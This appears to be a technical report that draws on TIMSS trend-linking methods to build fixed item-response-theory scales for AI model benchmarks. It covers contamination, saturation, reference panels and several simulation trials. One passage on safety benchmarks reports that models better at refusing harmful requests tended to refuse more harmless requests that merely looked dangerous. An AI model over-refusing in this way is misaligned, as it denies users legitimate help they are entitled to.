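Leaving out linking error matters little for a single link. TIMSS designs its samples to keep the standard error of a national average to 3.5 points or less. If the standard error is 3.5 points in both cycles and there is no linking error, the 95% margin of error for a change is about 9.7 points. An assumed linking error of 2 points increases that margin only to 10.5.

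### How errors add up over seven links

The error in a comparison across several cycles is the sum of the errors in the links between them. This sum grows more slowly with the number of links if the errors tend to cancel.

If the linking errors are independent, they tend to partly cancel. Their variances add, so k links with a standard error of L each have a combined standard error of L√k. A bias that is the same in every link never cancels, so after k links it is k times as large. The table shows both cases for eighth grade, assuming an independent error of 2 points per link in one and a constant bias of 1 point per link in the other. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the real TIMSS errors.

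| Comparison | Links | Combined independent error | Accumulated bias | 95% margin with sampling and independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | ±10.5 |
| 2015 to 2023 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | ±11.2 |
| 2007 to 2023 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | ±12.5 |
| 1995 to 2023 | 7 | 5.3 | 7 | ±14.2 |

The bias is half the size of the independent error after one link, equal to it after four and larger after seven. It is also harder to notice, because readers can see the independent error in the margin of error, while a bias of one point per cycle would look like slow, steady progress or decline.

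Such a bias could arise if, for example, teachers became a little more familiar with the trend items in every cycle. It would be hard to detect in the TIMSS results, because no item since 1995 has appeared in more than three cycles. A direct test would be to give today's pupils a set of 1995 questions, in booklets laid out as they were then, and compare their scores with those the chain predicts.

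The errors in real links between TIMSS cycles are probably partly correlated. Neighbouring links share the data of one cycle, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but TIMSS has changed its methods several times, which makes an identical bias in every link implausible.

### Extending the scale back to 1964

The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), which runs TIMSS, also tested mathematics in 1964 and around 1980, and science around 1970 and 1984. It never placed those studies on the TIMSS scale. Majoros first tried to link the mathematics results for four countries, then linked the results for all participating countries in both subjects in *Linking the first- and second-phase IEA studies on mathematics and science*.

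These studies share few items. In mathematics, 37 items link 1964 with 1980 and 18 link 1980 with 1995. In science, the two links have 32 and 13 items. Across the four links, Majoros found five items whose difficulty had shifted relative to the others, and she stopped using them as common items. That left 17 for the mathematics link between 1980 and 1995, compared with 84 trend items in fourth-grade mathematics in 2023.

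With so few items, random shifts in difficulty are less likely to cancel out. Suppose each item's difficulty drifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, and one logit equals 100 TIMSS points. The average drift of n items then has a standard deviation of 20/√n points, which is about 2 points for 84 items, 5 points for 17 and 5.5 points for 13.

A small set of items may also represent the whole test poorly. In the 1980 study, pupils' scores on the whole test had a correlation of 0.66 with their scores on the items that returned in 1995, and 0.88 with their scores on the items from 1964. Majoros accepts that the number of common items is a concern, but cites work by Wingersky and Lord showing that concurrent calibration can produce good links with five common items or fewer. Those links may be precise when the items are stable, but they could still be wrong if the items'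 difficulty has changed over 15 years.

Majoros calculated the mathematics link in two ways. One used item properties from the earlier study of four countries. The other kept the common items at their 1995 values, used data from all the countries and allowed for guessing on multiple-choice questions. The countries were in the same order both times, but the second method gave higher averages for nearly all of them, probably because it allowed for guessing. The order of the countries is therefore more certain than how far their averages are from the 1995 results.

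On the resulting scale, mathematics scores in England, France and Israel fell steeply between 1964 and 1980, while those in the Netherlands, Scotland and the United States were fairly stable. Over the same period, the time pupils had per question fell from about two and a half minutes (three hours for 70 questions) to one minute (75 minutes for 75 questions). NAEP's experience in 1986 is a reason to doubt that the common questions were equally difficult at both speeds. Time pressure cannot easily explain why three countries held steady under the same conditions, but it could account for part of the fall in the other three. The 1964 test was not given alongside the 1980 one, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

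## Which conditions of the TIMSS method hold for AI models

TIMSS tests samples of pupils whose average ability changes little between cycles, and it releases only some of its questions. AI evaluators test whichever models developers choose to release. These models improve quickly, and their training data may include the test questions. However, AI evaluators can give a stored model a new test years later, which is a large advantage because TIMSS cannot retest the pupils of 1995 as they were then.

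### A reference group

Within each country, TIMSS samples pupils from a defined population, such as everyone in eighth grade. A score of 500 therefore describes the average of school populations in 1995. Released AI models are not a sample of any population, and many are slightly modified copies of other models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the MMLU answers of 1,000 models from a public leaderboard. Only 869 were distinct, and these came from 50 combinations of model family and size.

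Copies distort any scale based on the average of all available models. Suppose five models have an ability of 0 logits and five have an ability of 2. The mean and standard deviation are both 1. If developers release ten copies of the stronger models, the mean rises to 1.5 and the standard deviation falls to 0.87. A model at 2 logits then drops from 1 to 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, although its ability has not changed.

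Copies do less harm to estimates of item difficulty. Paquin and Jain split the 1,000 models into two random halves and analysed each separately, and the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.992. But both halves came from the same leaderboard and probably contained near-copies of many of the same models, so the result does not show that the same questions would be hard for a later generation of models.

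The group that defines a scale need not be representative, as long as it stays fixed. The countries in TIMSS 1995 were not a random sample of the world's countries, yet a score of 500 kept its meaning when others joined. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use a fixed panel of nine models. Each model attempts each item 40 times, and they fit a Rasch model in which the nine abilities add up to zero. To score a new model, they hold the item difficulties fixed and estimate only that model's ability, so the zero point does not move however many copies of existing models other developers release. They add new items to the scale after the same nine models have attempted them.

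The average of nine hand-picked models means little in itself, but any group of AI models would soon go out of date as a standard of comparison.

### Overlap in ability

The American decline in fourth-grade mathematics between 2019 and 2023 was large by TIMSS standards, but it equals only 0.21 logits. Successive AI models can differ by several times as much. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports scores on two benchmarks of 33.2 and 53.6 for GPT-4o, and 74.9 and 85.7 for GPT-5. If all items on each benchmark were equally difficult and had a discrimination of 1, GPT-5 would be 1.8 logits ahead on the first benchmark and 1.6 on the second. Real items vary in difficulty, which flattens the relationship between ability and percentage correct, so the gap is probably larger, unless GPT-5 had seen more of the questions in training.

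Such gaps make linking harder, because an item that a model almost always passes reveals little about its ability. The Fisher information of an item measures how much one answer narrows down the estimate. For the two-parameter model, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, give the formula

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of success. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. When a is 1, an item matched to the model has P = 0.5 and yields 0.25. An item four logits too easy has P = 0.982 and yields only 0.018. About fourteen times as many of the easy items are therefore needed for the same precision, as the table shows.

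| How far the items are below the model's ability | Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 logit | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 logits | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 logits | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 4 logits | 98% | 0.018 | 1,415 |

Saturation is the loss of information that occurs when test items are too easy for the models taking them. A model that improves by half a logit gains 12 correct answers on 100 items matched to its ability, but less than one on 100 items four logits below its ability. Wang and colleagues report that Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but were more than 20% apart on its harder successor, SuperGPQA.

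Highly discriminating items lose their value even faster. An item with a = 2 yields four times as much information as one with a = 1 when both match the model's ability, but only a thirteenth as much when both are four logits too easy. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, found a similar pattern in the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities above 3.0. The strong models all scored practically the same on the most discriminating items, because those items only separated strong from weak models.

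The researchers then selected the 1,000 items with the highest information. On these items, the ranking of the strong models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human users' ranking, compared with 0.24 on the full set. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few strong models, but the improvement is large.

Faulty items also matter more when a model scores near the maximum, because most of its few failures may be faults in the test. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contain errors. In one case, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Removing the faulty items moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among 11 models.

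Models of intermediate ability can link two tests that differ widely in difficulty. Suppose an old test has 100 items of difficulty 0, a new test has 100 items of difficulty 4, and one model takes both. If the model's ability is 0, it will pass only about two of the new items, and the estimated difference in difficulty will have a standard error of 0.78 logits. With a model of ability 2, the standard error falls to 0.44. Using several such models or adding a third test of intermediate difficulty would reduce it further. Suitable models are easy to find, because developers release models of many sizes. Those in Paquin and Jain's collection range from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters.

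This does not help with items that are too hard for every panel member. When a new model is too strong for the existing items, Wang and colleagues search for items that it passes about half the time, then have the panel attempt them. If the new model is four logits above the best panel member, that member passes such an item 1.8% of the time and has a 48% chance of failing all 40 attempts. The panel therefore needs stronger members from time to time, and each addition creates a new link with its own error.

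### Unchanged items

TIMSS can keep its trend items out of circulation because it releases only a portion of the assessment, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes. It also tests a new group of fourth graders each time, so students who remembered questions from 2019 were not in the 2023 fourth-grade sample.

Most AI benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the web, so old test items can end up in the training data and become easier for newer models. Training on similar tasks can also make old items easier, even if the training data does not include them.

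Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, treat contamination as a failure of invariance. They compare a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, which test the same skill in words the model is less likely to have memorised. Small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording, after a correction for the difficulty of the paraphrases. Models trained only on the benchmarks' legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage.

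Xiao and Cheng then examined 47 public models on four benchmarks. The models ranked in almost the same order on the paraphrases as on the original questions, with a correlation of 0.997. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs that a model had benefited more than the others.

A fixed scale must measure how capable models are, while a leaderboard only has to rank them correctly. Xiao and Cheng's method cannot detect contamination that helps all models equally. If every 2026 model had seen the old items and no 2023 model had, the ranking within each year could be correct while the link between the two years exaggerated progress. The 47 models are also fairly old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

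The newest evidence shows large differences between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, by letting each one keep writing after it had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce other questions from the same tests, including 96% of the coding problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions. When the researchers rescored 20 benchmarks and counted every leaked item as wrong, the average score fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points for two of the models, 5.0 for the third and 16.6 for ERNIE, which dropped from first place to last.

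The rescoring exaggerates the effect of the leaks it finds, because a model might have solved some of those items anyway. It also misses items that a model has memorised but does not recite. The range from 1.3 to 16.6 points still suggests that a constant correction, like the one TIMSS made for the move to computers, would be wrong for many models.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports results for two AI agents on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with small changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones (0.6 logits), and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% (0.9 logits). These drops are three to four times the American decline in mathematics. Part of each drop may be due to the modified tasks being harder. One could measure that part by running agents that predate the original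 tasks on both versions.

Contamination has sometimes led a developer to abandon a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

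Other studies have found smaller effects. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimated that contamination added between 3.0 and 5.4 percentage points to MMLU scores, depending on the subject category. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models with 4 billion parameters trained on web text from different years. Models trained on text from after a benchmark's release did not give its correct answers a higher probability than the general trend predicted, which suggests that copies of the questions on the web had not helped them. However, larger models may memorise more, and the comparison does not cover the later stages of training, for which developers choose their data more deliberately.

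A few percentage points can matter on a logit scale, especially near the ceiling. A rise from 95% to 99% is 1.65 logits, compared with 0.27 for a rise from 80% to 84%.

Contamination and saturation leave few items suitable for linking. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear in training data, so the hard items hold most of the remaining useful information. Older models fail most of those hard items, so the items are poor for linking new scores to old ones.

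An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by linking tests through models instead of items. If an old model takes a newly written test, the new questions cannot have been in its training data. New models then take only the new test, so leaks of old questions do not matter, and each test has to stay secret only while it is in use.

### Test-takers who can return

A stored AI model can take both the old and the new version of a test, as often as the evaluator's budget allows.

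Retesting older models works best when their weights, the numbers that training produced, are available to download. Outsiders can use GPT, Claude and Gemini models only through a company's servers, and the company can alter or withdraw them. After a withdrawal, a model's recorded answers remain useful, but outsiders can't give it a new test. Truong and colleagues point out that developers update some models weekly or even continuously, so an estimate of ability may be out of date before anyone publishes it. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI warned in its GPT-5 documentation that results from live models may differ from those at launch.

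Evaluators can check whether a hosted model has been changed without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose giving the model a 40-item test and comparing its estimated ability with an earlier estimate. This check would miss a replacement of equal ability, so they also compare the model's answers to individual items with its saved answers. Because even an unchanged model does not repeat its answers exactly, they first measure how much its answers normally vary. They developed these checks for safety benchmarks, but they should also work for capability tests with calibrated items.

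A short test can reveal only large changes in ability. The information formula gives a standard error of 0.32 logits for 40 items that have a discrimination of 1 and match the test-taker's ability in difficulty. Two such estimates must differ by about 0.9 logits before the change is statistically clear, although more discriminating items would lower this threshold. A smaller change could go unnoticed and bias the link.

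A model's results also depend on how the evaluator runs it, so keeping the weights is not enough. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* lists GPT-5.4 at two settings, standard and "xhigh". Their scores are the same on one benchmark, but on the other they are 84.2 and 92.0, a difference of 0.8 logits. For linking, the test-taker is therefore the model together with its prompt, tools and settings. If any of these changes between tests, the evaluator has the same problem NAEP had in 1986, when old questions appeared in a new context.

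### A single ability

Placing all AI models on one scale assumes a single ability explains their results on all the items. Paquin and Jain tested this by dividing MMLU into STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and all other subjects. The correlation between ability in STEM and ability in the other subjects was 0.965, reliably below 1. A statistical model with two abilities also predicted unseen answers better than a model with one.

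For many purposes, 0.965 is close enough. It is probably so high partly because the collection ranges from very weak models to strong ones. Differences between similar models matter more to someone choosing among the best, and selecting the top 50 by overall MMLU score would miss about 22% of the top 50 for STEM.

Safety benchmarks fit a single scale much less well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation among models across eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked dangerous, so averaging the two abilities would hide the trade-off.

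TIMSS keeps mathematics and science on separate scales. AI evaluators can do the same for coding, mathematics or other domains, but each scale then needs enough suitable items and its own links between rounds of testing.

### Equal intervals

Any claim that AI progress has accelerated assumes that equal distances on the scale are equal gains in capability. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that no existing measure of AI justifies this assumption. In his view, the measures can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better.

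The distances on the scale depend on the chosen formula. With the logistic curve, the step from 27% to 50% correct is one logit and the step from 50% to 88% is two logits. Other curves can fit the same results about as well but would give different distances.

Even the logistic model does not require a scale in logits. Let φ = exp(θ) and δ = exp(b). When a is 1, the formula for the chance of success becomes

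P = φ / (φ + δ)

Both scales give the same probabilities, so test results cannot be used to choose between them. Progress across three successive models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 logits looks steady on the logit scale, but it appears to accelerate on the φ scale, where the same models have values of 1, 2.7 and 7.4.

Lewis uses time horizons to illustrate the problem. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. That increase is larger than all earlier AI progress combined when measured in minutes, but it is only 1.3 doublings.

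Lewis's other reason is that success on test questions is only a proxy for capability. Someone who answers six out of ten mathematics questions correctly is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who answers four. Similarly, equal increases in the odds of answering correctly could correspond to very unequal increases in what a model can do.

Researchers design AI benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Lewis notes that benchmarks released since 2024 focus more on reasoning and separate models more sharply than earlier ones. The apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024 could therefore come partly from the change in tests. If two measures both rely on these newer tests, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

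TIMSS scores are useful even though they have the same problem with intervals. Nobody has shown that 18 points represent the same amount of mathematics at 400 as at 600. But the finding that American scores fell to about their 1995 level does not depend on equal intervals, because it holds on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. A fixed scale for AI could also show, without equal intervals, whether a small model now matches the best large model of two years earlier.

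A conventional unit can also describe the size of a gain in a limited sense. In the Rasch model, a gain of one logit multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor. "The best model gained one logit in each of the past two years" is therefore a precise claim about answers to test questions. Lewis's objection applies to the further claim that capability grew by the same amount each year. A fixed scale cannot support that claim without outside evidence, such as the economic value of the work models can do.

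### Latent trait or average accuracy

Researchers also disagree about what a capability score should represent. Jo and Wilson (2026) contrast two theories in *Position*. In classical test theory, a model's capability is its expected average score on a set of questions, with every question counting equally. In item response theory, capability is a latent trait, an unobserved ability that explains the pattern of answers.

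The two theories can lead to different conclusions from the same results. Suppose a test has two items of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. Model A passes only the first and Model B only the second, so both have an accuracy of 50%. Under the two-parameter model, A has an estimated ability of 0.86 logits and B of −0.86, because success on the more discriminating item is stronger evidence of ability. A longer test would rarely produce such a large difference between models with equal accuracy.

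In Jo and Wilson's trial with seven open models, latent-trait estimates and accuracy generally ranked the models in the same order, but the latent-trait estimates sometimes separated models that accuracy did not. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) presents this as an advantage, because accounting for item properties could delay saturation and reduce the influence of mislabelled items.

Average accuracy is easier to calculate and explain, and it makes sense when the questions represent the work someone wants done. Jo and Wilson do not say which theory is correct. They accept simple scores as a practical tool for developers, but want evaluators to state their theory when they use scores to make claims about progress.

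Average scores on different tests are not directly comparable, so a scale that lasts for years needs something like a latent trait. An evaluator can still convert each model's estimated trait into an accuracy by choosing a fixed set of tasks and publishing the percentage that the model would be expected to pass, like the 86% predicted for Model Y in the earlier example. Once the best models approach 100%, the evaluator has to add a harder set.

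## Simulations and trials of linking with AI test data

Nobody can observe an AI model's true ability, so it is hard to tell whether a link between two real tests is correct. To get around this, researchers can simulate the answers of invented models whose abilities they have chosen, or hold back part of a real dataset and see how well the linked scale predicts it.

### When models have taken different tests

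Few AI models take every benchmark. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated how these gaps affect rankings. Ten invented systems attempted ten items 100 times each. Kang removed up to 70% of the system-item pairs and varied the difference in difficulty between the easiest and hardest items from 0.5 to 5 logits. Kang then ranked the systems by average success and by the two-parameter model, and compared both rankings with the true order.

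When the gaps were random, the averages still gave a usable ranking, and their correlation with the true order was 0.77 in the worst condition. When some systems took mostly easy items and others mostly hard ones, the correlation fell as low as 0.24. In Kang's example of how this happens, a system with an ability of 2.0 scores 73% on items of difficulty 1.0, and a system with an ability of −0.5 gets the same score on items of difficulty −1.5.

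The two-parameter model had an average correlation of at least 0.993 in every condition. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten systems lowers a perfect correlation to 0.988, so its rankings contained less than one such swap on average.

Missing scores in real AI test data are not random either. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that they carry information about capability, because newer models tend to be more capable. If evaluators give newer models only the harder benchmarks, plain averages will understate progress.

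Kang's simulation favours item response theory, as Kang acknowledges, because the same two-parameter model that generated the answers was then fitted to them. Kang therefore presents the results as a comparison of two methods under chosen conditions, and leaves open whether real benchmarks follow the model. The simulated systems also always took some of the same items, and no link is possible without such an overlap.

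### Adding datasets to a fixed scale

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), carried out the closest trial so far of the TIMSS idea on real AI data. Their version of fixed-parameter calibration has four steps:

1. A group of reference models answers the first dataset, and the researchers fit a curve to each item.
2. The researchers group items with similar curves into clusters and keep the most typical item from each cluster. These items are the dataset's anchors, and their properties stay fixed from then on.
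3. When a new dataset arrives, the researchers estimate the properties of its items while holding all the earlier anchors fixed. They then choose anchors from the new dataset as well.
4. A new model answers only the anchors. The researchers find the ability that makes its answers most likely, and use it to predict the model's score on the full datasets.

Models tested earlier do not need to be rerun. Joint calibration, by contrast, re-estimates all item parameters and abilities at every update, so old scores can shift.

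The curves allow for several abilities at once. The log-odds of success on an item are

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d

where each θ is a different ability, each a shows how strongly the item depends on that ability, and a higher d makes the item easier. With a single ability and d = −ab, this is the ordinary two-parameter model. A model that is good at mathematics and poor at common-sense reasoning can therefore have a high value on one ability and a low value on another. The method yields no single score like the 500 of TIMSS, and the researchers compare models by their predicted percentages instead.

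They tested the method on two collections of existing results. One had 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The other had 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, which they treated as separate datasets. They added the datasets one at a time and, at each step, compared the predicted scores on the newest dataset with the scores on all of its questions.

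With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were wrong by two to three percentage points on average. Random sampling would give a larger error, about 3.7 points on average for a model that passes 70% of a large dataset and is scored on 100 randomly chosen questions. The prediction error stayed about the same as the chain of datasets grew.

The table shows how closely the predicted ranking of models matched the ranking from the full datasets. Random sampling averages the answers to randomly chosen questions.

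| Method | Leaderboard, 25 questions per dataset | Leaderboard, 100 | Leaderboard, 200 | MMLU, 10 questions per subject | MMLU, 50 | MMLU, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Joint calibration | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fixed parameters | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Holding the old items fixed was almost as accurate as joint calibration. The advantage over random sampling was clear only with few questions, and on MMLU it disappeared by 50 questions per subject. The correlations of 0.98 are unsurprising, since 100 questions from each of 57 subjects make up 41% of MMLU.

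The choice of anchors mattered more. Using the most discriminating items as anchors, instead of typical items from each cluster, produced substantially larger errors. These items were bunched in a narrow part of the range, so they gave little information about models elsewhere. TIMSS balances its trend items by content for a similar reason.

This trial does not show that a scale can stay fixed for years. The researchers added the datasets in random order, so later datasets were no harder than earlier ones on average, and the models did not become more capable along the chain. The TIMSS equivalent would be one group of pupils taking every test from 1995 to 2023 in the same week.

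The check is also limited because the researchers predicted a model's score on the newest dataset from its answers to 100 anchor questions in that same dataset. The low error shows that the anchors summarise a dataset well, but it is weaker evidence that a unit of ability is the same size in the sixth dataset as in the first.

### How many models a calibration needs

Habba and colleagues found that 25 reference models gave unstable results on the leaderboard datasets, but about 100 were enough for reliable results. On MMLU, 25 were adequate. Paquin and Jain found that many leaderboard entries are near-copies, so a set of reference models may contain fewer useful ones than its size suggests.

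*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem by simulation. Standard item response theory software was written for human tests, which have many test-takers and relatively few items, whereas AI benchmarks tend to have few models and thousands of items. The usual methods also work best when abilities follow a bell curve, but AI models may form clusters, such as small and large models.

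Jiang and colleagues took item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks, generated answers under three versions of the theory and ran 18,000 conditions. They compared four ways of estimating the results:

- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item properties that best explain the answers, averaging over the possible abilities of each model.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of values that are compatible with the answers.
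- Variational inference replaces this slow sampling with a faster approximation.
- The fourth method trains a neural network to estimate the abilities and item properties.

The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. An evaluator with a large benchmark and a few dozen models whose abilities are clustered may therefore have no dependable method.

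Accurate predictions can hide this problem, because different sets of item properties can predict nearly the same scores. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports a poor fit for tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that shortens benchmarks to about 100 questions. On a measure of how badly the fitted curves match the data, where values below 0.08 are acceptable, tinyBenchmarks scored between 364 and 647. These values are so extreme that the measure itself may have failed. TinyBenchmarks was fitted with up to 15 abilities on data from 395 models. Habba and colleagues also estimated several abilities from a pool of 395 models, so their accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate item properties.

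Wang and colleagues calibrated their items with a panel of only nine models. To test how much the scale depended on any one model, they removed each in turn and re-estimated the item difficulties. A typical item moved by about 0.1 logits, and the 95th percentile ranged from 0.34 to 0.52 logits across tests. These changes largely cancelled out when they used the new difficulties to score the removed model, whose estimated ability changed by at most 0.08 logits.

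The typical movements were still 2.5 to 3.6 times larger than random variation in the answers would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right. Item difficulty therefore depends partly on which models take the test. Having each model attempt every item 40 times cannot remove this dependence, because repeated attempts measure the nine models very precisely but do not show how a tenth would differ.

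### Thousands of models as common test-takers

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* describes common-person linking on a larger scale than would be possible with pupils. The researchers used 3,467 to 4,680 models to calibrate each of five benchmarks. Calibrating all of a benchmark's items in a single run would have been too slow, so they divided each benchmark into 6 to 50 parts and calibrated the parts separately.

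Every model had answered every part, so the researchers could link the parts by matching the mean and spread of the models' abilities, as TIMSS does with the two sets of results for its 2019 pupils.

The curves fit well or acceptably on all five benchmarks. But the parts came from the same benchmark, so their content was already similar. Separate benchmarks can differ more, even when their subjects sound alike. The researchers found that model rankings on GSM8K and on the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU had a correlation of only 0.74 when based on estimated ability, and 0.50 when based on plain accuracy. Thousands of common test-takers can make the estimate of the average conversion between two such tests very precise, but the conversion will still be inaccurate for many individual models.

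The same researchers tested whether the calibration works for newer models. They calibrated ARC, a set of school science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024. They then used that calibration to estimate the ability of each of 322 later models, once from a short test and once from all the items. With the most precise version of the short test, the two estimates differed by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.084 when the researchers split the models at random instead of by date. The abilities in this study ranged from about −3 to 3, so the increase is small.

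A separate trial left out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, which has a different internal design from most of the others. The average difference was 0.091, so newer models were harder to place than models of an unfamiliar design. The trial cannot show why, but the newer models may have been more capable or seen more of the questions in training.

Neither trial would detect a leak that affected all the items equally, because the short test and the full set would overestimate the later models' ability by the same amount. Predicted percentages would also match the observed ones, because the inflated ability and the outdated item difficulties would cancel out.

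### Models stronger than the reference group

A scale for AI models has to work for models more capable than any in the original reference group. Wang and colleagues tested this with five models from families not in their panel of nine. Three of their four tests concern safety or truthfulness, and the fourth measures how well models follow instructions with constraints. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and test, the model's estimated ability fell outside the panel's range.

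For six of the seven new models, the researchers generated about 50 new items near the model's level and estimated their difficulty from the panel's answers, holding the panel's abilities fixed. They then re-estimated the model's ability from the old and new items together. The table shows the results in logits. "Short test" means an adaptive selection from the old items.

| Test and model | Panel's range | All old items | All old items plus new | Short test | Short test plus new |
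|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests, Falcon-H1R-7B | −0.76 to 1.05 | 3.60 | 3.28 | 4.91 | 3.12 |
| Refusing harmful requests, phi-4 | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| Refusing harmful requests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −0.76 to 1.05 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 2.01 |
| Accepting harmless requests, Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.27 to 0.81 | −2.20 | −2.22 | −1.81 | −2.34 |
| Following constrained instructions, Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
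| Resisting pressure to agree, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −2.44 to 2.18 | 3.13 | 2.96 | 1.78 | 2.35 |

New items helped most when the old test was short. Adding them reduced the average disagreement between estimates from the short test and from the full set of old items from 0.68 to 0.31 logits. In three of the six cases, the new items hardly changed the estimate from the full set, which suggests that a large set of old items can still place a model that is somewhat beyond the panel's range.

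The remaining disagreements are much larger than the reported uncertainty. With the new items, phi-4 has an ability of either 2.26 or 2.80, depending on which old items the calculation includes. The standard errors are only 0.03 and 0.05 because the calculation treats the difficulty of every item as known exactly.

The difficulty of the new items is quite uncertain. On the test of refusing harmful requests, the best panel member has an ability of 1.05, and Falcon-H1R-7B has an ability of about 3.28. The best panel member will therefore pass an item matched to Falcon only about four times in 40 attempts, and weaker members will pass it even less often. The estimate of its difficulty depends on those few successes and on the assumption that the Rasch curve has the right shape at its lower end. In an earlier check with the panel models, the Rasch model's predicted pass rates for generated items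 typically differed from the observed rates by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Random variation alone would produce a difference of about eight points.

Only one of the six cases involves a capability test. In that case, the model's ability as estimated from the old items was less than half a logit above the panel's range, and the new items raised this estimate by 0.38 logits. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were at least 1.6 logits apart, so a scale for leading models would often have to extend much further above the panel's range.

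### Carrying the uncertainty forward

A realistic standard error has to include the uncertainty in the link. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. The data come from four consecutive quarters of the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam whose questions change constantly. Each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers and tens of thousands of items.

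The researchers calibrated each quarter separately, and each calibration produced many plausible sets of item properties instead of a single best set. They took 200 sets from each quarter and calculated a slope and intercept for each set to convert it to the third quarter's scale. If the common items determine the link poorly, the 200 conversions differ widely, and this spread carries over into the final item properties. TIMSS also calculates several conversions, but only five, one for each of its plausible values.

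Uncertainty about the slope matters most for test-takers far from the middle of the scale. Suppose the intercept has a standard error of 0.05 logits, the slope has one of 0.03, and the two errors are independent. The link then adds a standard error of 0.05 logits for a test-taker at 0, 0.08 at 2 and 0.13 at 4. Most pupils are near the middle, but the AI models that attract the most interest are usually at the top.

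Jewsbury and colleagues compared their results with a single calibration of all four quarters together. The two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.998, and the two estimates of average ability in each quarter differed by at most 0.08 units. The new method slightly understated the uncertainty, with standard deviations that were on average 2% to 9% too small, depending on the item property and the amount of data.

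The comparison shows that the method can reproduce a joint calibration without repeating it, but not that the joint calibration is correct, because a gradual leak of the common items would affect both. The method also requires different test-takers in each period. AI evaluators who link tests by running the same models again would break this condition and count some evidence more than once. They could still calculate many conversions instead of one, but would need a different formula to combine the periods.

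### A trial with rising ability

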